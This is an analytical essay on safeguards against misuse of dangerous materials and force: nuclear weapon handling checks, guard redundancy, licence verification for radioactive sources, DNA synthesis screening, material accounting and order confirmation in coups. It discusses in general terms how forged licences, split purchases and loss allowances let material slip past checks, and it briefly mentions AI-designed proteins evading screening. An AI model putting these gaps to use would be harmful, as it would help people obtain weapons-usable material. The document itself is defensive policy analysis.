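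Four groups should have checked what the missiles contained: the crew that opened the store, the crew that towed the pylons, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew. The first check involves shining a torch through a small window in each missile, which takes about 45 minutes for a whole store, according to the Defense Science Board. Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, the Air Force's own inquiry, found that the pylon had left the store within 22 minutes of the doors opening. A controller approved the move without looking up the pylon in the available database. The navigator made the last check before take-off but looked at only one missile, on the wing where the load was correct.

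One member of the squadron did notice, and told a colleague by telephone that the pylon had not been through her workshop and was not ready to go. He could not find the pylon on his schedule, so he rang the team at the store, who told him he had the wrong schedule. He then checked another schedule and notes on an office whiteboard. Both listed the pylon, so he let the move continue. He had used a separate channel, but the team's information, the second schedule and the whiteboard all contained the same error. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the operation if he had rung her back.

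The shared belief that the missiles were harmless explains much of the failure, but the Defense Science Board found that the checks had also been weakening for years without inspectors noticing. To save time, crews had begun connecting the trailer before the first check was finished. Some did not think that an instruction to "verify" the contents meant physically looking at them. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed handover by serial number each time bomber weapons changed hands, although it kept that rule for the warheads of land-based missiles.

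At Barksdale the missiles sat unnoticed on the aircraft for nine hours, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* recounts. The crew sent to tow them away then followed the procedure and found the warheads. The flight crew could have dropped the missiles in an emergency, but could not have armed or launched them. The two safeguards that worked, a physical inspection and the controls on arming, did not depend on the schedule being correct.

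### Can extra people make things worse?

A fifth group reading the same schedule would probably not have stopped the flight. Three years earlier, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan had argued that extra people can even reduce security. American officials were rushing to put more guards on nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, and Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that the extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce.

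He gave three reasons. An added component can bring a new way for everything to fail at once. Ghaffarzadegan explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines: each extra engine makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the aircraft. The equivalent for a guard force is an insider. If each guard had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working for the attackers, a force of 5 would contain at least one traitor about 0.5% of the time, and a force of 20 about 2% of the time. (These figures are illustrative too.)

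Sagan's second reason is shirking, in which people relax because they expect a colleague to do the job. The third is overcompensation. People who feel well protected take more risks, which offsets the added protection.

Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security at Harvard University, accepted that these things happen but argued that the outcome depends on how strong they are. Sagan had illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone, and supposed that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, two guards then succeed 84% of the time, five succeed 56% of the time, and six never succeed. Bunn instead assumed that each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The force's success rate then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100%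 and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

Bunn found the multiplying version more plausible, since experienced people all over the world use large guard forces. The nurses' results also fit it better. Working in pairs made individual nurses less effective, but on average a pair still caught more errors than one nurse working alone.

He also described ways that more guards can help. Guards at some American power stations had said that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a bigger force might stand and fight. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among twenty is much less so. A small force may also have too few people to apply the two-person rule. But Bunn added to Sagan's list of drawbacks that hiring in a hurry can mean weaker background checks and overtired guards.

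Other replies questioned whether redundancy was the right idea. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought it had little relevance to protecting nuclear sites, because a guard, unlike a backup engine, often cannot do the whole job alone. Westrum, in *Increasing the number of guards at nuclear power plants*, argued that an installation's culture matters more than the number of guards, and that adding guards to a badly run plant is unlikely to help much. The decay of the checks at Minot supports his argument.

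*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation to model Sagan's three mechanisms. Shared failures made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking made the fall worse. Overcompensation alone did not reverse the gains from adding guards, but it left the system more exposed to a shared failure. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not how often real guard forces behave this way, because Ghaffarzadegan had to assume the strength of each effect.

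Bunn proposed measuring these effects in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. The guards know when a test is happening, so they are probably more alert than usual, which would make shirking especially hard to detect. Thirteen years later, on a panel recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed.

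## What checks govern the release of dangerous materials, and can they stop hoarding?

Guards and second signatures protect dangerous material in storage, but much of it also leaves legitimately. Hospitals, factories and laboratories buy radioactive sources, microbes and synthetic DNA from suppliers they may never meet, so somebody has to confirm that each buyer is entitled to the material. Sometimes a public authority does this. In other cases the supplier may rely on the buyer's own papers, which is like checking a suspicious message by ringing the number printed in it.

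### Who vouches for the buyer?

In the United States, hospitals that use radioactive sources to treat cancer and firms that use them to check welds for flaws need a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues these licences, as do 40 states under agreements with it.

The rules for radioactive material depend on its quantity. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes five categories in *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). Category 3 starts at the amount that is enough to permanently injure someone who handles it and extends to just under ten times that amount. Category 2 runs from ten to a thousand times that amount, and category 1 covers anything larger. Categories 4 and 5 are unlikely to cause permanent injury.

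For the two most dangerous categories of radioactive material, the NRC's *Additional requirements for transfer of category 1 and category 2 quantities* (2013) requires the seller to verify the buyer's licence with the authority that issued it, or through the NRC's own verification system. For category 1, the seller must also confirm that the buyer is allowed to receive material at the delivery address. This confirmation is out-of-band because it comes from a body that the buyer does not control.

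Sellers of smaller quantities have more choice. Under *Transfer of byproduct material*, the current rule in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), a seller may read a copy of the buyer's licence or accept the buyer's written statement that it has one. A seller may also ask the regulator, but only if no other method is readily available or the seller wants to make sure. The NRC last amended this text in 1978.

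Even the stricter rule has an emergency exception. If the verification system is down and nobody at the licensing authority answers, the seller may accept the buyer's written assurance for a category 1 or 2 shipment and must confirm it by the end of the next business day. This lets a hospital get an urgently needed radioactive source during an outage, but the seller may not discover a fraudulent buyer until after delivery.

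The United States is stricter with the pathogens and toxins on its list of "select agents". A laboratory must register to hold them, the FBI screens the people who will have access, and a federal programme run by the health and agriculture departments must approve each transfer before the sender ships anything. The recipient must report when the package arrives, or if it is overdue. Congress first ordered controls on these transfers in 1996, the year after a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by post from a culture collection.

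Synthetic DNA is harder to police because most buyers have no licence for a supplier to check, so the supplier has to form its own judgement. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how DNA manufacturers like his own company do this. They compare each order with known pathogens and toxins, and if something matches, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it.

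| Material in the United States, December 2026 | Who confirms that the buyer is entitled to it |
|---|---|
| Radioactive sources, categories 1 and 2 | The authority that issued the licence, directly or through the NRC's system |
| Radioactive sources, category 3 and below | The seller, who may rely on the buyer's copy of the licence or written statement |
| Listed pathogens, and listed toxins above exempt amounts | A federal programme, before each transfer |
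| Synthetic DNA bought with federal research money | The supplier, under a policy that takes full effect in October 2027 |
| Most other synthetic DNA | The supplier, if it chooses to check |

### The covert purchases

GAO investigators tested the category 3 rule by trying to buy radioactive material with a forged licence. They set up shell companies and approached two American suppliers. Both accepted the licence, took payment and shipped a category 3 quantity. GAO photographed the deliveries in November 2021 and March 2022. An investigator inspected each package and refused it, so the material never left the control of the supplier or the shipper.

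The NRC adds that a third order failed because somebody identified the licence as fraudulent. GAO describes what is probably the same attempt, in which a foreign supplier, about to make a sale, contacted the state that had supposedly issued the licence. The state recognised the forgery and called the FBI. The supplier lost the sale by checking, which no American rule required it to do.

Three attempts are too few to estimate how often a forgery would succeed, but they do show what a direct check adds. The forgery failed with the seller that consulted the supposed issuer and succeeded with the two that relied on the buyer's copy. In investigations in 2007 and 2016, GAO had also altered genuine licences and used them to obtain commitments to sell it dangerous quantities. It did not try to buy category 1 or 2 material this time, because sellers of that material would have had to check the licence.

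GAO recommended that the NRC immediately require sellers to verify category 3 licences with the issuing authority. The NRC agreed to require this, but not immediately. It could have ordered sellers to telephone the regulator, but its officials told GAO that there was not enough reason to do so. Instead, it reminded licensees of the existing rules and continued work on a new regulation, which it expected to finish no earlier than the end of 2023.

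### Why the rule did not change

The proposed regulation would have made sellers of category 3 material use the NRC's verification system or contact the licensing authority. According to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024), two of the four commissioners approved the proposal and two approved only parts of it. The commission announced that it could not reach a decision, and the Federal Register (2024) recorded the end of the project that April. The commission had also split two to two in 2009 over whether to track category 3 sources nationally.

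Crowell, in *Rulemaking Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, supported the rule because it addressed the weaknesses GAO had found. Caputo, in *Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112*, objected that it would affect more than 4,000 licensees at a net cost of $23.1 million, with no quantified gain in safety or security. Caputo also cited a 2017 staff assessment that found no case for tighter controls, and an NRC database that listed only one event involving a category 3 source between January 2017 and February 2024.

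The database is weak evidence on this point because a buyer who successfully used a forged licence would appear in it only if somebody later discovered the fraud.

The cost argument depends on which harms the commission counts. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. The NRC said its main concern in assessing one is prompt deaths and direct radiation injuries (quoted in the Washington Times, 2024). Category 3 material is unlikely to cause many of either. GAO also counts evacuation, clean-up and lost use of buildings. It estimates that a category 3 dirty bomb could cost billions of dollars and that the evacuation could kill hundreds of people.

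In 2019, an accident at the University of Washington released radioactive caesium from a source smaller than category 3, and the clean-up and other costs came to $156 million. The rule would pay for itself if it had about a 15% chance of preventing one such event ($23.1 million ÷ $156 million). For an attack costing $2 billion, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability, but these thresholds are low enough that the missing "quantified benefit" looks like a poor reason not to require a telephone call.

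GAO reports that the NRC had taken no further action on direct verification by March 2026. The NRC has also postponed work on security features that would make licences harder to forge, and expects to finish it in early 2027.

A licence check on buyers does not stop theft. In April 2019, a technician in Arizona stole three radiography devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, meant to release their contents at a shopping centre. Police arrested him before he could do so, after a two-hour standoff.

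### Ordering DNA

In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported a comparable test of companies that make DNA to order. With the FBI's approval, they ordered genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus, which caused one of the deadliest pandemics on record. Screening was voluntary, and 36 of the 38 suppliers shipped the material. The researchers did not build the virus, and the result does not show that an ordinary buyer could have done so.

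American policy has changed twice since the researchers placed those orders. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal research money, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Suppliers qualified by stating that they followed the framework, which they could do on a public website or directly to the customer and the funding agency, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Researchers therefore relied on the supplier's own word that it was careful.

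A presidential order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement appeared on 5 November 2026. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the standards institute NIST has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers by posing as an adversary. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

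The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A supplier who checks the sale does not learn what the owner later makes. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This moves the check from the sale to each use, much like a coded lock on a weapon.

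Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of the journal *Science*'s reporting, reports several specialists' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that many older synthesisers remain in use and that the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Kevin Esvelt, one of the MIT researchers, said the policy would make misuse harder but regretted that it covers only federally funded scientists.

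Private laboratories and companies can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. Gammack argues that this penalises careful suppliers, because screening costs money and a less careful competitor may win the order. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would require suppliers generally to screen. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill. Even without such a law, American rules may influence suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign firms may adopt them to keep access to American customers.

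Screening software needs maintenance as well. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past the software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that these designs would be dangerous, and screening companies issued fixes before the study appeared.

### A second person in the laboratory

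Someone who already works with a pathogen does not need to order it. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had spent unusually long evening hours alone in a containment laboratory shortly before the letters were sent. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial. A National Academies review found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and some of his colleagues never accepted the FBI's conclusion.

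If the FBI was right about Ivins, his case clearly supports a two-person rule. He was authorised to be in the laboratory, so he would have passed checks on his identity and entitlement, but a colleague in the room would at least have made secret work harder. Military laboratories adopted two-person rules for some of this work after the attacks. Some laboratories also value the practice for safety, because a companion can help when somebody tears a glove or collapses.

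Many scientists opposed applying the two-person rule generally. A second person in a high-containment laboratory is also at risk of infection, and in a cramped space may cause the kind of accident the rule is supposed to help with. Animals and cultures need attention at night and on weekends, when a small team may not have two qualified people free. The second person may also be unable to tell an approved experiment from an unapproved one, since both can involve the same tubes and movements. The Air Force's requirement that each team member understand the task would be hard to meet in a research laboratory, where only a few people may understand a given experiment.

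Extra companions also need access, which raises Sagan's problem that a larger guard force contains more potential traitors. Cameras avoid this and expose nobody to infection, but somebody has to watch and understand the footage.

In 2009, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a new national reliability programme for laboratory staff because it saw too little evidence that such a programme would stop insiders. Federal rules adopted in 2012 nevertheless require laboratories with the most dangerous listed agents to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep monitoring them afterwards, though the rules do not require two people in the room.

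Critics of the two-person rule were right that a companion may miss a skilled colleague's misuse. But that is a stronger reason not to rely on the rule than to go without it where two trained people are already on shift.

### How a hoard can grow through proper releases

Hoarding means building up more of a material than its stated purpose requires. A check on each release may never detect it, because each release can be acceptable on its own while the total grows. GAO pointed out that its shell companies could have accumulated a category 2 quantity through several category 3 purchases. A seller would have had to consult the regulator about a single order of that size, but each seller would have seen only one modest order.

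A seller can keep a running total of what each customer buys from it, but sellers or regulators need a shared record to track purchases across sellers. Even a shared record can miss a hoard. Suppose a laboratory is licensed to buy 100 grams of a material each month, and it buys the full amount but uses only 90 grams. Its purchases match its licence, but after a year it has 120 grams that nobody expects it to have. To discover this, somebody has to compare purchases with use and then count the stock. That person should not be the one who looks after the stock. An army unit could build up a reserve in the same way by drawing slightly more training ammunition than it fires. A register of transfers also cannot include weapons that somebody makes in secret.

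The United States tracks its most dangerous radioactive sources in a shared record, the National Source Tracking System. Licensees must report each transfer of a category 1 or 2 source to it by the end of the next business day. The system does not cover category 3 sources, so no national running total would reveal that one buyer is accumulating them. In 2022, 30 of the 39 states that issued their own licences also did not enter category 3 licences in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing database.

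Checking a purchase against a total is also harder than checking that a licence exists. NRC officials told GAO that full automation was impractical because licences are so complex. A computer would have to work out how much the buyer already had and whether the new purchase would put the buyer over the limit.

DNA suppliers face the same problem with less information. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says that the 2024 framework would have required suppliers, from October 2026, to consider a customer's orders together as well as one by one. The requirement would have covered only orders placed with the same supplier. Under the new policy, the FBI and other authorities will receive reports of flagged orders and could compare them across suppliers, but they will not receive reports of orders that nobody flags.

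A thief who obtained a register of everyone's holdings would know where to find the materials. Suppliers may also be reluctant to show competitors their customer lists. A regulator can reduce both problems by keeping the register to itself and telling a seller only whether a sale may go ahead.

### The theft at Luch

In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to roughly 90%. He took it in about twenty small amounts between May and September. The institute's accounts allowed for some loss in processing, and each amount was small enough to fall within that allowance, so nobody at Luch noticed. Police found the uranium by chance that October, when they stopped Smirnov at a railway station with acquaintances they suspected of another theft.

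The haul contained about 1.35 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a weapon. That is roughly a twentieth of the International Atomic Energy Agency's 25-kilogram benchmark for the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. Smirnov hoped to sell the material but had not found a buyer. A patient thief, or several, could have kept stealing, and the accounts showed no sign of the theft.

A second person at the bench or a radiation detector at the gate might have deterred him. The failure in the accounts was more basic, because the institute treated an assumed loss of uranium as though it had measured one. If the real loss was smaller than this allowance, the difference could go missing without showing up in the accounts.

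### Why cumulative accounts help

Nuclear plants look for such losses by drawing up a material balance for each period:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

With perfect measurements and no loss, the result would be zero. Real measurements contain random errors, so the result is usually a little above or below zero, and that variation can mask a small theft. Adding up the results over many periods makes the theft easier to detect.

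Suppose that a thief takes 50 grams a month from a plant whose monthly balance has a random error with a standard deviation of 100 grams. (These figures are illustrative.) After n months, the thief has taken 50n grams. The random errors partly cancel, because some are positive and some negative. If they are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total is 100√n grams. The theft therefore stands out from the error by a ratio of:

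50n ÷ 100√n = 0.5√n

The ratio doubles when the period quadruples. If the plant investigates when the total exceeds three standard deviations, it has a 50% chance of detecting this theft after 36 months and would raise a false alarm in about one of every 740 such tests.

The calculation changes if the instruments have a constant bias, an error in the same direction every time. A bias of 50 grams a month could cancel out the theft in the accounts, or produce an identical shortfall when nobody has stolen anything. The accumulated error grows with time just as the theft does, so waiting does not help to tell them apart.

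Plant operators usually know only roughly how large their measurement biases might be. If that uncertainty has a standard deviation of 25 grams a month, the total error after n months becomes √(100²n + 25²n²). The second term eventually dominates, so the ratio can never exceed 50 ÷ 25, or 2.

| Months | Uranium stolen | Theft ÷ error, random error only | Theft ÷ error, with uncertain bias |
|---|---|---|---|
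| 1 | 50 g | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 200 g | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 800 g | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 36 | 1,800 g | 3.0 | 1.7 |

On these assumptions, the plant would never, on average, reach its threshold of three standard deviations, however long it waited. One recalibration against an independent standard would help more than additional months of the same measurements. Measuring scrap and waste instead of assuming a percentage helps for the same reason.

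Smirnov took about 300 grams a month, six times as much as the thief in the example. A plant with these random errors, no bias and a proper monthly balance would have had an even chance of detecting him after the first month. Luch's real measurement errors may have been much larger, but even with accurate instruments, an allowance that nobody tested against actual losses would have hidden the theft.

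Large cumulative discrepancies can also have innocent causes. In 2003, Japan reported that its Tokai plant, which separated plutonium from used reactor fuel, had recovered about 206 kilograms less over 25 years than its records implied. A review reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kilograms, largely by correcting estimates of how much plutonium the fuel had contained and how much had gone into waste. Nobody found evidence of theft, but a plant with a discrepancy that large would have trouble ruling out the theft of a much smaller amount.

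### Counting the stock

Sealed radioactive sources are easier to account for than uranium in a processing plant because they are separate objects that staff can count. Current NRC rules require licensees to verify every week that their category 2 material is still there, which is meant to limit how long an insider's theft could go unnoticed. In *Modernizing Requirements Relating to the Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2 Quantities* (2026), the NRC proposes to drop this requirement. It argues that many such sources are in devices staff use every day, so staff would soon notice if one were missing.

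That is reasonable for a radiography device that goes out on jobs each morning. It is less convincing for a spare in a locked cupboard. The person who handles a source every day may also be the insider. The NRC also cites the low likelihood of "inadvertent loss", which has little bearing on deliberate theft.

The same proposal would stop requiring these sites to have a backup means of communication and to repeat background checks every ten years on people with unescorted access. The NRC reports that the repeat checks have never led a licensee to withdraw anyone's access. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 31 March 2027 as the date for the final rule, so the weekly count is still compulsory for now.

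Stocktaking can reveal how unreliable the records are even when nobody has stolen anything. In early 2009, a spot check at the Army's Fort Detrick institute found 20 vials of a virus in a box that should have contained 16. The institute stopped most of its work to count everything, and found more than 9,000 vials that were not listed in its database. Many were left over from earlier researchers. The institute would not have noticed if some of these unlisted vials had disappeared.

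In *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, published that same year, the National Academies nevertheless advised against routine vial counts. Microbes, unlike uranium, multiply, so someone could remove a trace, grow more of it elsewhere and leave every vial in place. A count that matched the records would then give false reassurance. The Academies preferred to control who can reach the stocks and to count material only when it is in transit.

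## How have confirmation and control of ammunition affected coups?

In a coup, people inside the state, usually army officers, turn its weapons against the government and try to take power within hours or days. A stock count may not reveal a missing crate until weeks after it has gone, which is far too late to stop them. Other officers have to decide quickly whose orders to follow, so governments try to show them who is really in command. Governments also try to prevent any single commander from having both the troops and the means to use them.

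### Why officers join or stand aside

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing power* that most officers caught up in a coup back the side they expect to win. He drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Earlier writers had treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, in which officers choose the side they agree with. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of the book by the historian Danny Orbach (2017), reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They were thinking of their own interests and their soldiers. Another review, The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, adds that officers did not want to sacrifice their men to a lost cause, which helps to explain why most coups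 cause few deaths.

Singh borrows from game theory the idea of a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose that two commanders must each back either the government or the coup. If they choose the same side, it wins. If they choose differently, their troops fight each other, an outcome that both value at 0. Commander A dislikes the coup, and values a government victory at 3 and a successful coup at 2. (These numbers are illustrative.) If A thinks that B will join the coup with probability q, joining is worth 2q to A and staying loyal is worth 3(1 − q). A therefore joins if:

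2q > 3(1 − q), or q > 0.6

If a message raises A's estimate of q from 50% to 70%, he will join a coup he dislikes, even though his opinion of the government hasn't changed. B is making the same calculation about A, so a false report can become true if both of them believe it. Singh calls creating such a belief "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook.

Broadcasts have an advantage over telephone calls in a coup. One person can learn from a call that the president is still in command, but others do not know that this person has heard it. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, Singh said that a broadcast reaches many people quickly and creates common knowledge, meaning that each listener knows the others have heard it too.

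During a coup, a depot officer who calls to confirm that an order is genuine also learns something about who is likely to win.

A confirmation seems to have mattered in each of the four coups below, which is partly why they are well known. These selected cases can illustrate how confirmation might stop a coup, but they cannot show how often it does.

### Berlin, 20 July 1944

At 12.42 pm a bomb exploded at Adolf Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg, who had planted it, flew back to Berlin believing Hitler was dead. His fellow conspirators on the staff of the Reserve Army, which controlled the troops inside Germany, had adapted a real emergency plan called Valkyrie. Regional commanders already reported the readiness of their Valkyrie units to this staff every Friday (Jander, 2019, *Coup by Teleprinter*), so an order to mobilise them would have looked like an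 ordinary use of the plan.

The conspirators sent their orders by teleprinter, a machine that prints messages at a distance. The text, reproduced in von Stauffenberg (1944), *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group*, announced Hitler's death, accused party leaders of trying to seize power, and transferred executive power to the army under Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben. Genuine officers sent it over a genuine channel, but Hitler was alive and Witzleben had no right to the command he claimed.

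General Friedrich Fromm, the head of the Reserve Army, was one of the first to check whether Hitler was dead. He telephoned Hitler's headquarters, and Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel told him that Hitler was alive. Fromm then refused to take part, so the conspirators locked him up and issued orders in his name.

Major Otto Ernst Remer made the best-known check. His guard battalion had orders to seal off the government quarter in Berlin, but an officer attached to the battalion suspected a coup, and Remer went to see the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. Goebbels put him through to Hitler by telephone. Hitler asked whether Remer recognised his voice, and Remer, who had met him when receiving a medal, said he did. Hitler told him to crush the revolt, and the battalion changed sides.

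Remer used a separate channel, but Goebbels chose it and placed the call. Remer could identify the speaker only by voice, which a voice clone could now imitate. Much of the story also rests on Remer's own account, and he remained a committed Nazi after the war and had reason to exaggerate his role.

Besides the call, which turned one battalion, radio broadcasts reached every commander in the country. The conspirators had failed to take over the radio stations, and Orbach writes that even some of their supporters began to desert once Goebbels announced that Hitler was alive. Until 9.05 pm, Stauffenberg kept sending messages saying that Hitler was dead. Hitler himself spoke on the radio about 12 hours after the explosion, according to WW2 on Deadline's *The July 20 plot on Hitler’s life* (2020).

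Jander thinks the conspirators relied too heavily on the formula "Orders = Obedience". Because Hitler survived, soldiers were also still bound by their personal oath to him, so the news that he was alive affected their sense of duty as well as their view of who was likely to win.

### Algiers, April 1961

Four French generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers on the night of 21 April 1961. All four had left active service, so they had no legal authority over the troops there. But they had held some of the highest posts in the French forces, and many officers in Algeria had served under them. Their leader, Maurice Challe, had commanded all French forces in Algeria until the previous year.

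Challe called on the other regional commanders to join him. Those in Oran and Constantine refused, according to Akarinohon's *Algiers putsch of 1961*, an online encyclopaedia entry. But the general at Constantine later wavered and sided with the rebels for a time.

On 23 April President Charles de Gaulle forbade every soldier, on television and radio, to carry out the rebels' orders. Many conscripts in Algeria heard him on their own transistor radios, so officers who sympathised with the coup could not keep the message from them. Some units then refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within three days.

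De Gaulle confirmed to the whole army at once that he was in charge, in a broadcast. Soldiers knew his voice and uniform, so nobody had to ring Paris to check. The conscripts may have needed little persuading, however. Three-quarters of voters had backed self-determination for Algeria in a referendum that January, and few conscripts wanted to prolong the war. In Singh's terms, the broadcast may have mattered most because it let each reluctant conscript know that the others had heard the same order.

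### Madrid, February 1981

On the evening of 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 members of the Civil Guard, Spain's militarised police, took the lower house of parliament hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets. The plotters told other officers that King Juan Carlos supported the coup and that General Alfonso Armada, who had long served in the royal household, would be at the palace with the king.

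General José Juste, who commanded an armoured division near Madrid, rang the palace and asked for Armada. The king's secretary replied that Armada was not there and was not expected. Juste then held back the division, although one small column still went to join Tejero. Juste had asked about something the plotters had told him and the palace could check immediately, so the answer exposed a false claim about the king before the king had said anything.

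Juan Carlos spent the evening telephoning the regional commanders, and shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform to oppose the coup. Singh told On the Media that the king defeated the coup with that broadcast. But his calls seem to deserve much of the credit, because most of the commanders had stayed in barracks in the hours before the broadcast.

The general in charge of the Madrid region reportedly said later that he had stopped the coup because the king told him to, and that he would have stormed parliament if the king had ordered it. For an officer like him, the calls confirmed who was giving the orders but not whether the orders were lawful. Historians still disagree about how far the king's earlier conversations with Armada had encouraged the plotters.

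### Turkey, July 2016

The officers who tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan on 15 July 2016 sent a martial-law order over the armed forces' message system. They also seized the state broadcaster and had a newsreader announce that the military had taken power. Singh thought the announcement lacked credibility because it was anonymous. A general who shows his face takes a personal risk, so viewers can infer that he expects to win.

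Meanwhile, rumours spread that Erdoğan had fled and was asking Germany for asylum. Shortly after midnight he appeared on the news channel CNN Türk by video call, with the presenter holding her phone up to the studio camera. Viewers could see that he was alive, free and answering a journalist they knew. He asked people to go out into the streets. Crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup.

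The Strategy Bridge lists CNN Türk among the broadcasters that soldiers took over, and treats the case as evidence against Singh because the plotters held the media and still lost. Singh says they did not shut the channel until after the call. Both statements can be true, and the order of events supports Singh on this point. Turkey fits less well with his view that civilians and street protests matter little, since Orbach gives the crowds a large part in the rebels' defeat.

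### Would the coups have failed anyway?

A leader's broadcast does not always stop a coup, even when listeners recognise his voice. On 11 September 1973, President Salvador Allende of Chile spoke on the radio several times while the armed forces moved against him. Nobody doubted that it was Allende, but the heads of the army and air force had joined the coup, and plotters in the navy and police had pushed aside the loyal heads of those services. The coup had succeeded by the afternoon. Confirmation helped de Gaulle and Juan Carlos because many officers were undecided or preferred to obey them.

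Orbach's main objection to Singh is that whose word carries authority depends on what officers believe. In February 1936, junior officers occupied central Tokyo with more than a thousand soldiers, claiming to be rescuing the emperor from treacherous advisers. Some senior generals were sympathetic. Emperor Hirohito then told his generals to put the revolt down and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if they did not. After that, nobody important could support the rebels, because they had based their cause on the emperor's authority.

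Orbach also points out that Singh's sample starts in 1950, which leaves out Tokyo and Berlin, and that seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana. Even in Ghana, some evidence counts against Singh's argument. The Strategy Bridge notes that plotters there controlled the flow of information in 1967 but failed because loyal middle-ranking officers confronted and arrested them.

Inaccurate reports can also defeat a coup. In August 1991, the plotters trying to remove the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian leader who opposed them. According to Orbach's summary of Singh, Yeltsin's side exaggerated how many soldiers were deserting. The plotters became so unsure that their troops would obey that they called off an attack on the Russian parliament.

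### Keeping ammunition away from troops

A battalion without ammunition is much less useful to a plotter, even if the plotter has convinced its commander. Storing the ammunition elsewhere divides the ability to use force, just as storing nuclear warheads apart from their missiles does.

Most armies store ammunition in bulk at guarded depots, partly because explosives are dangerous to live near. RECSA's *PSSM Handbook* (2023), a guide to stockpile security from an intergovernmental body for eastern and central Africa, gives two aims: weapons should work when needed, and only authorised people should have access to them. These aims correspond to the two sides of the always/never dilemma. A government that fears its own army may give more weight to "never" by issuing troops very little ammunition or putting the depot under a different command.

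There is little detailed public evidence of governments controlling ammunition to prevent coups. Governments have little reason to advertise that they distrust their soldiers, and an ammunition depot may be far from troops only because of safety rules. There is better evidence for measures with a similar effect. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge, 2016) describes how governments that fear coups ban live-fire exercises, which would put ammunition in soldiers' hands and give plotters a pretext for moving units. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) reports that Saudi Arabia has restricted fuel for its air force's training flights, which limits how far the aircraft can go.

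When ammunition is kept in separate custody, a plotter has to win over at least one more person. Suppose the battalion commander and the head of the depot each have a 30% chance of joining a coup. If they decide independently, both will join only 9% of the time. But if Singh is right, they will not decide independently, because each will be trying to guess what the other will do. If the same false broadcast would persuade both, the chance that both join is closer to 30%, and separate custody adds little protection.

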